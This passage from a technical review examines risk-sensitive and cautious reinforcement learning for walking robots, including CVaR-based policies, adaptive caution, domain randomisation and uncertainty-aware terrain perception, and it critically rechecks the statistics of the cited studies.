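| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
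| 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −1 | −3 |

Both alternatives did much worse than the exponential formula on Ant when friction and mass varied, and they hardly improved after the first 200,000 training steps. Schubert and colleagues conclude that an agent should react strongly even to slight unfamiliarity, as they believe the exponential formula does. But 1 − u gives a lower α than the exponential at every positive u, so it is the more sensitive of the two. The alternatives more likely failed because they made the agent too cautious. In a typical state, both give an α of zero, where the agent would consider only the single worst outcome, and at higher u their values have no meaning as a fraction.

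ARA links unfamiliarity to danger on the grounds that agents learn to avoid falling, which makes the states around a fall rare. This is plausible for a skilled walker, but a beginner falls constantly, so falls are familiar to it and walking is new. ARA could then discourage walking, which the agent needs to learn. Schubert and colleagues report a problem of this kind on Ant with constant friction and mass, where some runs stayed cautious, explored too little and performed badly.

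Lowering α also does little if the critic predicts no bad outcomes. If it predicts returns between 300 and 320 for a first step onto ice, lowering α from 1 to 0.05 reduces the value of that step only from about 310 to about 300.

Schubert and colleagues built ARA on DSAC, whose policy does not take α as an input. They explain that α is used only to update the policy network. The level of caution therefore varies from state to state during training, but a robot running the finished policy would not become more careful when it first encountered ice unless the policy kept learning.

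### Varying friction and mass

The first locomotion tests used the PyBullet versions of Ant and Hopper, with foot friction and torso mass varying by up to 20% between episodes. Schubert and colleagues compared ARA with a risk-agnostic DSAC agent and with three agents that used CVaR with α fixed at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

On Ant, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than that of every other agent. The fixed agent with α = 0.25 did slightly better than the one with α = 0.5 and the risk-agnostic one. The agent with α = 0.75 reached only about 60% of ARA's return, although 0.75 lies between two settings that did much better. If caution alone determined the results, its score should have been intermediate, so luck in training probably had a large influence.

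The order of the fixed agents reversed on Hopper, where α = 0.75 did best and α = 0.25 did worse. ARA roughly matched the best fixed agent and learned three times as fast as the risk-agnostic one. Matching the best fixed agent is more useful than a slightly higher return, because an engineer with a new robot would not know in advance which fixed value to pick.

The paper describes the 14% as better "generalization performance", but the agents were trained and tested on the same range of friction and mass. The result shows that ARA can learn one policy for varied conditions, but not how that policy would cope with a floor more slippery than any in training. The tests also measured return, not falls. When friction and mass varied by only 10%, ARA improved slowly on Ant, as it had with no variation, so its advantage there seems to depend on fairly large variation.

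### A seventh of the falls

ARA's most striking reported result is on the obstacle course BipedalWalkerHardcore, where it had the lowest failure rate throughout training. By the end, its failure rate was a quarter of the risk-agnostic agent's and a seventh of the fixed-α agents'. The agents with fixed caution therefore failed 1.75 times as often as the agent with no caution at all, so ARA's improvement over ordinary training is the fourfold reduction, not the more prominent sevenfold one.

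Part of the reduction probably comes from walkers that stayed upright without finishing. The study counts an episode as a failure only if the robot falls, so a robot that stalls in front of an obstacle until time runs out counts as safe. The reported returns make it possible to check whether this happened. Suppose a fixed-α agent falls in a fraction p of its episodes. Finishing earns about 300 points and a fall costs 100, so the agent's average return is highest if all its falls come just before the finish:

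$$\text{fixed-}\alpha\text{ agent}\;\le\;300-100p$$

ARA falls in p/7 of its episodes. If it finished all the others, its average would be lowest if every fall came at the start of the course:

$$\text{ARA}\;\ge\;300-400\cdot\frac{p}{7}\;\approx\;300-57p$$

If we ignore the small deduction for using the motors, ARA should therefore have the higher return even in the least favourable case. But the agents with α = 0.5 and α = 0.75 scored higher than ARA. If the factor of seven applies to those two agents, ARA must have ended many episodes without either falling or finishing the course. This probably also happens early in training, when no agent can finish the course and the easiest way to avoid a fall is to make little progress.

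The study doesn't report refusals separately, so readers can't tell how many of the missing falls became completed courses.

The number of training runs is also uncertain. The paper's text gives five runs per agent, with standard errors, while its checklist mentions standard deviations over ten. Five runs could be enough to show a difference if every ARA run had a lower failure rate than every risk-agnostic run. If the agents were equally likely to fail, that would happen by chance only once in 252 times. The published curves show averages and standard errors, so readers can't tell whether it happened here.

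On PyBullet's Walker2D, an easier task, ARA and a fixed agent with α = 0.25 both reached low failure rates sooner than the risk-agnostic agent. Schubert and colleagues report that ARA did so about 1,000 steps before the fixed agent, but they tested the agents only once every 10,000 steps, too rarely to measure such a small difference. ARA's return was about 23% higher than the fixed agent's, which closed almost a third of the gap to the risk-agnostic agent. It was still more than a quarter below the risk-agnostic agent's return.

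### Letting someone else choose

A policy can instead take α as an input, so that an operator can set it. Schneider and colleagues did this for a walking robot. Choi and colleagues at NAVER LABS did it earlier in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, training a wheeled robot to follow waypoints around obstacles. Their method, RC-DSAC, draws a random α for each training episode. Its better version also draws a new α each time it learns from a stored experience, so the network can learn about many levels of caution from the same experience.

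The tests covered 50 new simulated environments, with ten episodes in each. In one version the robot saw only what was ahead, and in the other it had sparse readings from all around. The table compares RC-DSAC with SAC, which has an ordinary critic.

| Agent | Collisions per episode, view ahead | Return, view ahead | Collisions per episode, sparse view | Return, sparse view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
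| SAC | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |

With the sparse view, lowering α from 1 to 0.25 in the same network cut collisions by 65% and return by only 3%. With the view ahead, lowering α below 0.5 reduced return by a tenth without improving safety further. The best level therefore depended on the sensors, which is a reason to keep α adjustable. The algorithm again mattered more than the level of caution, since switching from SAC to RC-DSAC at α = 1 accounted for three quarters of the total reduction in collisions with the sparse view.

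RC-DSAC, whose single network covers every α, had fewer collisions at α = 0.25 than a DSAC agent trained only for that setting, although one might expect the specialist to do better. RC-DSAC had 0.67 and 0.19 collisions per episode in the two versions, compared with 1.05 and 0.76 for the specialist. Each agent came from one training run, so the difference could be luck. Schubert and colleagues wanted to compare ARA with RC-DSAC but couldn't, because RC-DSAC's code was not public.

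Recent work suggests that operators should avoid the ends of the scale. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (Groom, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes an adjustable policy trained for a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Its performance deteriorated severely when α was below 0.05, probably because estimates based on such a small part of the predicted distribution are noisy. At its neutral setting, α = 1, the policy also behaved differently from one trained only to be neutral, because the two had learned from different experience. An adjustable policy set to neutral is therefore an imperfect stand-in for a risk-agnostic agent.

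None of this determines which α the operator should use. Zeng and Dixit choose α with an algorithm that compares the rewards of separately trained policies, and other researchers derive it from the robot's predictions.

### Switching when predicted returns spread out

In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a cautious policy for Unitree's four-legged Aliengo robot, then trained a rule for when to use it. The cautious policy, RALL, resembles distributional PPO with CVaR at α = 0.5. During training, the robot could receive a large penalty whenever its tilt, joint speeds or torques exceeded a set limit.

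RALL kept the robot upright much longer than ordinary PPO, PPO with a wider range of randomised conditions, or RMA, which trains a policy to infer hidden properties of its surroundings. The table gives the average time before a fall, as a share of the full episode, for robots carrying a load while random 100-newton forces pushed them.

| Load and ground | PPO | PPO, wider range | RMA | RALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
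| Rolling ball, flat | 21% | 17% | 22% | 95% |
| Rolling ball, rough | 19% | 15% | 19% | 30% |
| Fixed arm, flat | 14% | 20% | 18% | 99% |
| Fixed arm, rough | 13% | 15% | 15% | 32% |
| Moving arm, flat | 25% | 25% | 24% | 44% |
| Moving arm, rough | 21% | 18% | 22% | 29% |

The robot arm weighed about 4.5 kilograms, more than the 1 kilogram of extra mass in the standard training range, so this tested performance in unfamiliar conditions. RALL also landed safely in 93% of attempts to walk off a 40-centimetre platform, compared with 44% for RMA and 14% for PPO. At 45 centimetres, its success rate dropped to 31%, still the highest.

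The cause of these gains is less clear. The random penalties can hardly be responsible, because each step beyond a limit had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of incurring one. A 100-point penalty therefore averages 0.01 points per step. CVaR at α = 0.5 can at most double the weight of any outcome, raising the average penalty to at most 0.02, while matching the commanded velocity earns up to 5 points per step. The benefit could come from the extra weight on ordinary falls or from the distributional critic itself. Shi and colleagues didn't include a risk-agnostic agent with the same critic in these tests, so the results don't show which.

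The switching rule uses the *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the predicted return. The robot uses the cautious policy when the range is wide and a risk-neutral one otherwise. On a simulated track, the range widened as robots stepped off platforms and crossed obstacles. At the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, the switching controller had higher returns than the fixed policies, but this test did not measure falls.

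Shi and colleagues chose the interquartile range because outliers barely affect it, but for a robot the outliers may be the falls. Gait A from the two-gait example earns 100 points in 95% of episodes and nothing in the rest, so its 25% and 75% quantiles are both 100 and the range is zero. The rule responds to dangers that affect a large share of outcomes, so it would treat this gait as perfectly safe even if the critic predicted the rare failures correctly.

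### Caution that relaxes during training

Other researchers adjust caution as learning proceeds. *DRL-ORA* (2023) argues that a fixed level is often a poor choice because some stages of learning are riskier than others. *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2023) applied adaptive caution to a tiny drone flying among obstacles.

Zhang, Corcodel and Zhao (2025), in *Bipedalism for Quadrupedal Robots*, used a similar idea to teach a Unitree Go2 to walk on its hind legs. They trained it with distributional PPO and the Wang measure. At step t of T, their setting is

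$$\beta_t=-0.2\left(1-e^{-(t/T)/\mathrm{CV}}\right)$$

CV is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the predicted return divided by its mean. β starts at the neutral value of 0. By the end of training, it is −0.17 if CV is 0.5 and −0.08 if CV is 2, so greater uncertainty keeps the agent closer to neutral. The formula never gives a positive β, so the agent is never risk-averse. It also averages CV over all the simulated robots, so a robot about to fall gets the same β as one walking steadily.

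In ordinary tests, the adaptive policy stayed upright in 96.4% of episodes, about the same as the neutral policy and PPO (both 96.2%) and slightly more than a fixed cautious policy (92.2%). The differences were much larger when a 10-newton force pulled down on each forearm and the commanded speed exceeded the training range.

| Policy | Success rate with forces on the forearms | Spread |
|---|---|---|
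| Adaptive | 60.1% | ±41.8 points |
| Fixed, cautious (β = 0.2) | 32.7% | ±26.8 points |
| Fixed, neutral | 1.6% | ±0.9 points |
| PPO | 2.9% | ±0.3 points |

The spread makes the adaptive policy's average hard to trust. If the spread is across the three training runs shown in the learning curves, success rates of 84%, 84% and 12% would produce almost exactly this average and spread. It is also odd that moving away from neutral in either direction helped so much. A policy trained with a fixed risk-seeking setting of −0.2 never learned to walk, so the gradual change at least made that setting usable. Zhang and colleagues think the growing optimism helped by encouraging exploration, which is a different benefit from avoiding danger.

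### Adjusting caution on the move

A safety filter can adjust caution while the robot moves, without retraining the policy. Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026), in *SafeMind*, define a function h that is positive while the robot is safe, such as the distance between its tilt and the largest allowed tilt. At each moment, the filter changes the policy's command as little as possible while keeping

$$\mathbb{E}[\dot h]+a\,h-\kappa\,\sigma_h>0$$

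The first term is the expected rate of change of h, a is a constant, and κ sets the level of caution. σ_h measures uncertainty about that change, due to both randomness and incomplete knowledge of the robot's surroundings. Suppose h = 0.2, a = 2 and σ_h = 0.1. With κ = 1, the safety margin may shrink by up to 0.3 per second. With κ = 3, the limit is 0.1 per second, so the filter intervenes earlier. SafeMind adjusts κ as conditions change.

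Zhang, Shu and Mo report 3 to 10 times fewer safety violations with their filter than with other controllers, in tests that included two real four-legged robots. The filter differs from those controllers in several ways, so this figure doesn't measure the benefit of adjusting κ. Its mathematical guarantee applies only between changes of foot contact, and many falls begin with a bad footfall.

*UPPS-RL* (Yang, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, offers the most direct comparison of fixed and changing caution. Yang applied Schneider and colleagues' method and added a second network that predicts danger from the terrain and the robot's motion. As the predicted danger rises, β moves from −1.5 (risk-seeking) to 1.5 (cautious). Yang tested the robot in simulation on steps up, steps down and pits, each in three sizes, with 40 trials per obstacle for every setting. The table averages the results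 over all nine obstacles.

| Setting | Refused | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, cautious (β = 1.5) | 42.8% | 11.7% | 45.6% |
| Fixed, mildly cautious (β = 0.8) | 28.3% | 14.7% | 56.9% |
| Fixed, neutral (β = 0) | 13.6% | 17.8% | 68.6% |
| Fixed, risk-seeking (β = −1.5) | 0.6% | 18.1% | 81.4% |
| Adaptive | 26.9% | 9.2% | 63.9% |

The adaptive setting failed about half as often as the neutral one, with a success rate five percentage points lower. It succeeded far more often than the most cautious setting, without a higher failure rate. No fixed setting in the table, and no random mixture of them, had a failure rate as low as the adaptive setting's 9.2%. This is good evidence that a robot can benefit from changing its level of caution as it acts, although it comes from one trained policy and one danger network.

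Most of the gain came from medium-difficulty obstacles. On an 8-centimetre step up, the adaptive robot succeeded in 80% of trials and never failed, while the cautious one refused 95% of the time. On the hardest step up and the deepest pit, both robots almost always refused. Yang also added a separate recovery policy that takes over when the predicted danger is very high. It reduced the average failure rate to 5.3% and barely changed the success rate.

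Of the adaptive robot's 33 failures, 20 happened on a single obstacle, a 12-centimetre step down. Caution made the robot less safe there. The most cautious fixed setting failed in 80% of trials and the risk-seeking one in 40%, a gap too large to put down to chance. Yang attributes this to the reward, because tipping over ended a training episode at once and spared the robot further penalties for collisions and stumbles. The predicted returns therefore lacked the especially bad tail that would have taught a cautious robot to stop. A danger network can recognise such a step and raise β, but that only helps if a higher β makes the robot safer.

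## Does caution learned in simulation hold up under changed conditions?

Whether caution learned in simulation helps or hurts depends on how conditions change. Zeng and Dixit tested their policies under eight simulated changes. The most cautious policy scored nearly twice as much as ordinary PPO under two of them, but PPO scored highest under two others. Theory explains part of this pattern, because it covers accidents that become more frequent but not new kinds of accidents.

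### Three tests that share a name

Researchers use "generalisation" for at least three kinds of test. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between tests whose conditions come from the training distribution and tests whose conditions come from a different one. It treats the move from simulation to reality as one instance of the wider generalisation problem. That move is worth listing as a third kind because nobody can write down everything that changes.

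| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New draws from the training range | Particular values, but not their range | Schubert and colleagues' 14% gain on Ant |
| Conditions outside the training range | The range itself, or something training never varied | Shi and colleagues' robot carrying a 4.5-kilogram arm after training with up to 1 kilogram of extra mass |
| A real robot | Everything the simulator gets wrong | The ANYmal step trials |

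Success in the second test doesn't guarantee success in the third. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) measured how much disturbance a Laikago, a four-legged Unitree robot, could take before it fell. With a pacing gait, the simulated robot carried 20 kilograms of extra load and climbed a 13-degree slope, while the real one managed 8 kilograms and 4 degrees. With a trotting gait, the two carried similar loads (9 kilograms in simulation and 10 in reality), but the simulated robot climbed an 11-degree slope and the real one only a 4-degree slope.

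The drop in score from training to test can also mislead, and it is less informative than the score under the new conditions. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model that performs at chance level in both has no drop. Similarly, a robot that stands still earns about the same on every floor.

### Why caution might help

Maximising CVaR, as Majumdar and Pavone explained, prepares an agent for a world in which bad outcomes are up to 1/α times as likely. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended this to tasks with many steps. They imagine an adversary who multiplies the probability of what happens at step t by a factor δₜ. For every possible episode, these factors must satisfy

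$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

A policy's CVaR at level α equals the worst average outcome an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of events, provided it makes no sequence of events more than 1/α times as likely. With α = 0.05, that limit is 20. If a robot slips in 1% of training episodes, its CVaR accounts for conditions in which it slips in up to 20%. If the robot falls only after two separate slips, the slips share the limit, so each could become about 4.5 times as likely if the increase is split equally.

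Lasting changes reach the limit quickly. Suppose a worn motor makes each step of some bad episode 1% more likely than in training. Multiplied together, these increases pass the limit of 20 after about 300 steps, or six seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second. Dynamic CVaR applies the measure again at every step, which corresponds to an adversary who can do the worst each time. It would cover more of these changes, but Chow and colleagues describe it as very conservative.

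However small α is, neither version covers an event that never occurs in training, such as a ramp for an agent that has only walked on flat ground.

Caution can still help with new events, either by luck or because they resemble the events the policy was designed for, as an experiment by Chow and colleagues shows. An agent crossed a grid with 80 obstacles, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. Chow and colleagues computed one policy to minimize average cost and a cautious one to minimize CVaR at α = 0.11. They then made 20 altered maps by shifting about half the obstacles by one cell, and ran each policy 20 times on each map. In 400 runs each, the average-cost policy crashed more than 120 times and the cautious policy crashed 5 times. The cautious policy's successful routes had only 4% higher cost.

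The theorem doesn't explain this result, because the obstacles were now in cells that had been free in training. The cautious agent had kept its distance from obstacles in case a random move pushed it into one, and that distance also protected it when an obstacle moved. A safety margin learned for one hazard can therefore protect against another if the same behaviour avoids both.

### A bound that is too loose to use

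Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, connect caution and robustness in another way. They prove that when the physics changes, a policy's average return J changes by at most

$$|J-\hat J|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D\,\left(\max_s V(s)-\min_s V(s)\right)$$

Here Ĵ is the return under the new physics and V(s) is the value of state s under the old physics. D is the largest difference between the old and new physics in the probability of any set of next states. A similar bound applies when the physics stays the same but the robot's observations are wrong.

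An engineer can't control D but can narrow the gap in value between the best and worst states. Raising the worst state's value would narrow the gap, but training for the single worst case makes agents too timid. Ying and colleagues instead require the CVaR of the return to stay above a minimum, the same kind of constraint that Zeng and Dixit later used.

The bound justifies trying caution, but little more. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 198, so a change of D = 0.01 allows a loss of nearly twice the gap between the best and worst states. The bound is even looser in MuJoCo because the physics is deterministic. Even a slightly heavier body ends up in a different next state, so D equals 1.

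Ying and colleagues tested their algorithm, CPPO, on five MuJoCo bodies, with ten training runs for each. When they changed a body's mass or added noise to its observations, CPPO scored higher than ordinary PPO, especially on Swimmer and Hopper. But CPPO also scored higher on these two bodies before any changes (183 against 122 on Swimmer, and 3,145 against 2,726 on Hopper), so its advantage under changed conditions may come partly from better training. Two weaker algorithms lost little when conditions changed, because they had scored poorly to begin with.

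Certifying the safety of walking controllers also remains an open problem, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026). For now, evidence of safety has to come from experiments.

### Eight simulated changes

Zeng and Dixit trained six kinds of policy on flat ground: ordinary PPO and five versions with a CVaR floor, at α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All six used the same reward, network and training conditions, so this comparison isolates the effect of caution better than most. During training, joint stiffness varied between 22 and 27, joint damping also varied, and the observations contained random noise.

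The researchers trained ten policies of each kind from different seeds. They ran each policy in 1,000 parallel simulations under eight changed conditions and recorded the average and CVaR of the return.

| Change | Details | Which policies did best |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting observations | Errors in measured velocity that accumulate | Cautious; α = 0.05 scored nearly twice as much as PPO |
| Delay | Joint commands arrive 0.05 seconds late | Cautious; α = 0.05 scored nearly twice as much as PPO |
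| Rough ground | Height differences of up to 10 cm | Cautious |
| Pushes | A random sideways or forward jolt every 5 seconds | Cautious |
| Friction | Random values from 0.3 to 0.7 | α = 0.25 |
| Jitter | Old observations replace new ones 60% of the time | α = 0.25 |
| Joint stiffness | Random values from 10 to 50 | PPO |
| Incline | A 20-degree slope | PPO |

The paper's abstract reports nearly twice the performance of other methods "in unseen environments", but this applies to only two of the eight. In those two, both the average and the CVaR nearly doubled, so the cautious policy didn't sacrifice one to improve the other. A policy that keeps its balance despite noisy observations may also cope better with observations that drift or arrive late, much as staying away from obstacles helped the grid agent when they moved.

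The results for stiffness and slope are harder to explain. Zeng and Dixit suggest that PPO won because these two conditions are closest to training. But the slope was 20 degrees, whereas training was on flat ground, and the stiffness range was eight times as wide as in training. Another possibility is that vigorous steps help on a slope and a cautious policy avoids them. Kirk and colleagues warn that improving generalisation in some settings could harm it in others, and the mixed results of these eight tests are consistent with that warning.

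None of these scores is a failure rate. The two-second episodes also left little time for a stumble to become a fall, and with pushes five seconds apart, at most about two in five episodes would include one.

### From simulation to a ramp and grass

Zeng and Dixit then tested three of the policies on a Unitree Go2. Motion-capture cameras measured the robot's velocity, so the trials did not depend on the robot's own estimate. On flat ground, every trial succeeded and PPO earned the most reward. The policies differed more clearly on the ramp, which the robot had to cross at 0.7 metres per second.

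| Policy | Reward per second, flat | Success on ramp | Time on ramp | Reward per second, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR floor, α = 0.05 | 1.05 | 55% | 19.0 s | 0.95 |
| CVaR floor, α = 0.25 | 1.31 | 70% | 12.5 s | 1.32 |
| PPO | 1.35 | 30% | 7.4 s | 1.18 |

The most cautious policy took short steps and failed mostly by not managing to climb. The policy with α = 0.25 trotted steadily and failed mostly by drifting off the side. PPO was fast but lost its balance after unexpected contacts. It had the lowest success rate on the real ramp even though it had come first on the simulated slope, so the simulated test predicted real performance poorly.

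On grass, the most cautious policy had the highest success rate. But at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, it stopped advancing once a hidden cone trapped its foot, whereas the α = 0.25 policy stepped over the cones.

The number of trials is uncertain. Zeng and Dixit state that they ran 15 per policy on each surface, but of the six success rates on the ramp and grass, only the 60% for α = 0.25 on grass is a whole number of successes out of 15. Rates of 70% and 30% would require 10.5 and 4.5 successes. Rounding to the nearest 5% can't explain the mismatch, because no count out of 15 would round to 70% or 30%. All six rates would fit 20 trials.

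The number of trials affects how much the results can support. With 20 trials, two equally good policies would produce a gap as wide as the one between α = 0.25 and PPO on the ramp about 3% of the time. With 15, that probability would be between 3% and 14%, depending on which of the nearest whole counts is used. On grass, having 20 trials would lower the same probability for α = 0.05 and PPO from 11% to 8%. The trials also appear to have used only one trained policy of each kind, so they are weaker evidence about the training methods than the ten-seed simulations.

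### Letting a bandit choose

Since no α was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among its three policies as it walked. They used a *multi-armed bandit* algorithm, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The robot tries each policy once. From then on, it always uses the policy with the highest score

$$U_k=\hat\mu_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\,v_k\ln(3/\delta_e)}{N_k}}+\frac{3B\ln(3/\delta_e)}{N_k}$$

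Here μ̂ₖ is policy k's average reward per turn so far, vₖ is the variance of those rewards, Nₖ is the number of turns the policy has had, and B is the range of possible rewards. δₑ is a small probability that shrinks as the test goes on. The last two terms are large for a policy with few turns, so the robot keeps trying policies it has rarely used. As the policies get more turns, these terms shrink and the choice depends mainly on average reward.

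A turn lasts 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds. In seven trials on each surface, the algorithm settled within two minutes on PPO for flat ground and α = 0.25 for the ramp, where α = 0.25 also had the highest success rate. On grass, it stopped using α = 0.05, the policy that succeeded most often, and split its turns almost evenly between the other two.

The algorithm looks only at the training reward, and α = 0.05 earned the least per second. (Zeng and Dixit's text names PPO as the highest earner on grass, but their table shows α = 0.25.)

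The short turns make this worse. A robot that falls once a minute falls in one turn out of 300. If the fall reduces that turn's reward to zero, the average drops by a third of one percent, far less than the 11% difference in reward between α = 0.05 and α = 0.25. Over a whole 80-second trial, a robot that falls also loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. Multiplying each policy's reward per second by its average time before failure gives about 78 points per trial for α = 0.05, 67 for α = 0.25 and 70 for PPO. The safest policy would have scored highest if the same reward had been counted over whole trials.

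Comparing policies over whole trials is slow and expensive. If PPO fails in 45% of trials and the cautious policy in 15%, as they did on grass, detecting this difference with the usual error rates takes about 33 trials of each policy. PPO would fail in about 15 of its trials, and those falls may break the robot before the comparison is finished.

The algorithm also assumes that each policy's average reward stays the same. A robot that walked from grass onto a ramp would still rely on what it had learned on grass. Zeng and Dixit suggest using only recent turns, which would add another setting to tune.

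### Varying the training conditions

Domain randomisation addresses the main gap in the theory by making more events possible in training, and it also makes the CVaR guarantee more useful. Suppose training draws floor friction evenly from 0.2 to 1.2, and the robot will work in a warehouse with friction between 0.2 and 0.25. Such floors make up 5% of the training range, so they are 20 times as common in the warehouse as in training. If nothing else differs, the robot's average return there can't be lower than its CVaR at α = 0.05. The guarantee still wouldn't cover a floor with a friction of 0.15.

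*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) was an early paper to combine the two ideas. The researchers varied the torso mass, friction, joint damping and joint inertia of a simulated Hopper, and trained policies on either all episodes or only the worst ones. They then tested the policies on a grid of values for these properties.

| Training | Average return | 10% quantile | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
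| One fixed set of conditions | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Random conditions, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Random conditions, worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Random conditions, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Randomisation nearly doubled the average. Training on the worst tenth then more than doubled the 10% quantile and lowered the average by only 5%. The algorithm was otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that caution has a benefit beyond that of randomisation within a known range. The 5% quantile improved much less, so performance was still poor in a small share of conditions.

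Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a cautious policy with the torso mass fixed at 6 and the other three properties varying. It worked across a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass also varied in training. As on the grid, training with some disturbances helped with one that was not included in training.

Randomisation can make a policy slower. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with the Laikago robot, a trotting policy trained with randomised mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay reached only 0.9 metres per second, compared with 1.1 without randomisation. The robot didn't need randomisation to walk, since policies trained without it also worked on the real Laikago. Randomisation also didn't make up for poor design choices, as policies without an estimate of body velocity, or with very stiff joints, failed on the real robot even after randomised training.

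Training with delays of up to 20 milliseconds did raise the longest delay the robot could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds. But the real Laikago's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so it didn't need the extra tolerance. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend varying only the properties that a simulator is likely to get wrong.

Frey and colleagues similarly wrote in 2026 that randomisation makes policies resilient but produces an average solution that doesn't suit any particular robot or place. Many newer controllers estimate properties of the robot and its surroundings as it walks, and adapt to them.

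### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

The remaining approach is to have the robot recognise when it can't trust its information, which a learned return distribution doesn't do by itself.

Brunner, Miki and colleagues, in *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, presented one such method for ANYmal in 2024. A network reconstructs the terrain from noisy measurements and also predicts how wrong it may be. For a true height y, a predicted height ŷ and a predicted variance σ², it learns to minimise

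$$\frac{(\hat y-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$$

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term, so the loss is lowest when σ² matches the network's typical squared error. σ² captures noise in the measurements. The method also accounts for uncertainty in the network itself by making several predictions with slightly different networks and adding the variance between them. The policy receives the total as an input, and a final round of reinforcement learning trains it to respond.

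In simulation, the robot had to cross flat ground with a patch of unreliable measurements in the middle. Brunner and colleagues counted how often it refused to enter the patch over 20 runs at each noise level. The policy with uncertainty estimates began refusing at lower noise levels than one without them, and neither learned to refuse without the final training. Because the ground was flat, every refusal was unnecessary, and a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The test therefore shows that the robot responds to uncertainty but does not show whether it falls less often.

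The hardware demonstrations are more persuasive, although the paper gives no counts. A real ANYmal would not step off a box when it couldn't see past the edge. With tape over its front camera, it waited until its side cameras had captured the ground ahead.

In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to opposite effect, so that the robot keeps walking without its camera when the camera is unreliable. They first train a teacher policy with an accurate terrain map that they sometimes remove, so the policy also learns to walk by feel. A second policy, which receives only depth images, learns to imitate the teacher. A gate controls whether the images reach this second policy.

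Uncertainty also rises when the camera is working properly, for example when the edge of a gap leaves its view while the robot is jumping over it. Wang and colleagues therefore train the gate separately, on labelled examples of clean and corrupted images. To keep it from switching rapidly back and forth, the gate closes when confidence in the images falls below 0.5 and reopens only at 0.8.

A simulated Go2 ran 100 episodes on each terrain with images that were blocked, noisy or partly covered. The table gives the percentage of successful crossings.

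| Training | Rough flat | Uphill | Downhill | Upstairs | Downstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice without the map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice without the map, no gate | 96 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 91 |
| Practice and gate (PROOF) | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Most of the robustness comes from training without the map, and the gate adds the rest. The test corruptions were stronger forms of the three kinds used in training. When Wang and colleagues tried two new kinds, stripes and reflection-like ovals, the share of corrupted images that the gate missed rose from 3% to 24%. The gate's performance therefore depends partly on which faults its designers thought to include, as it does with domain randomisation.

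Tests on a real Go2 covered six kinds of corruption on flat ground and stairs at three commanded speeds, with five trials of each combination. The robot failed in 7 of the 180 trials, all on stairs. Five of these failures occurred in the ten stair trials where the robot was moving under heavy motion blur, which was not one of the three corruptions used in training. With only five trials per combination, even a combination with no failures could have a true failure rate as high as 45%.

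Whether a robot should stop or carry on depends on the terrain it can't see. Walking by feel works on stairs and slopes, where a foot reaches the next surface within a few centimetres. At the edge of a box, a robot walking by feel would go over the side, so it is better to refuse to continue, as Brunner and colleagues' method does. Neither method would detect a slippery floor that looks normal, because both base their estimates on the visible shape of the ground.
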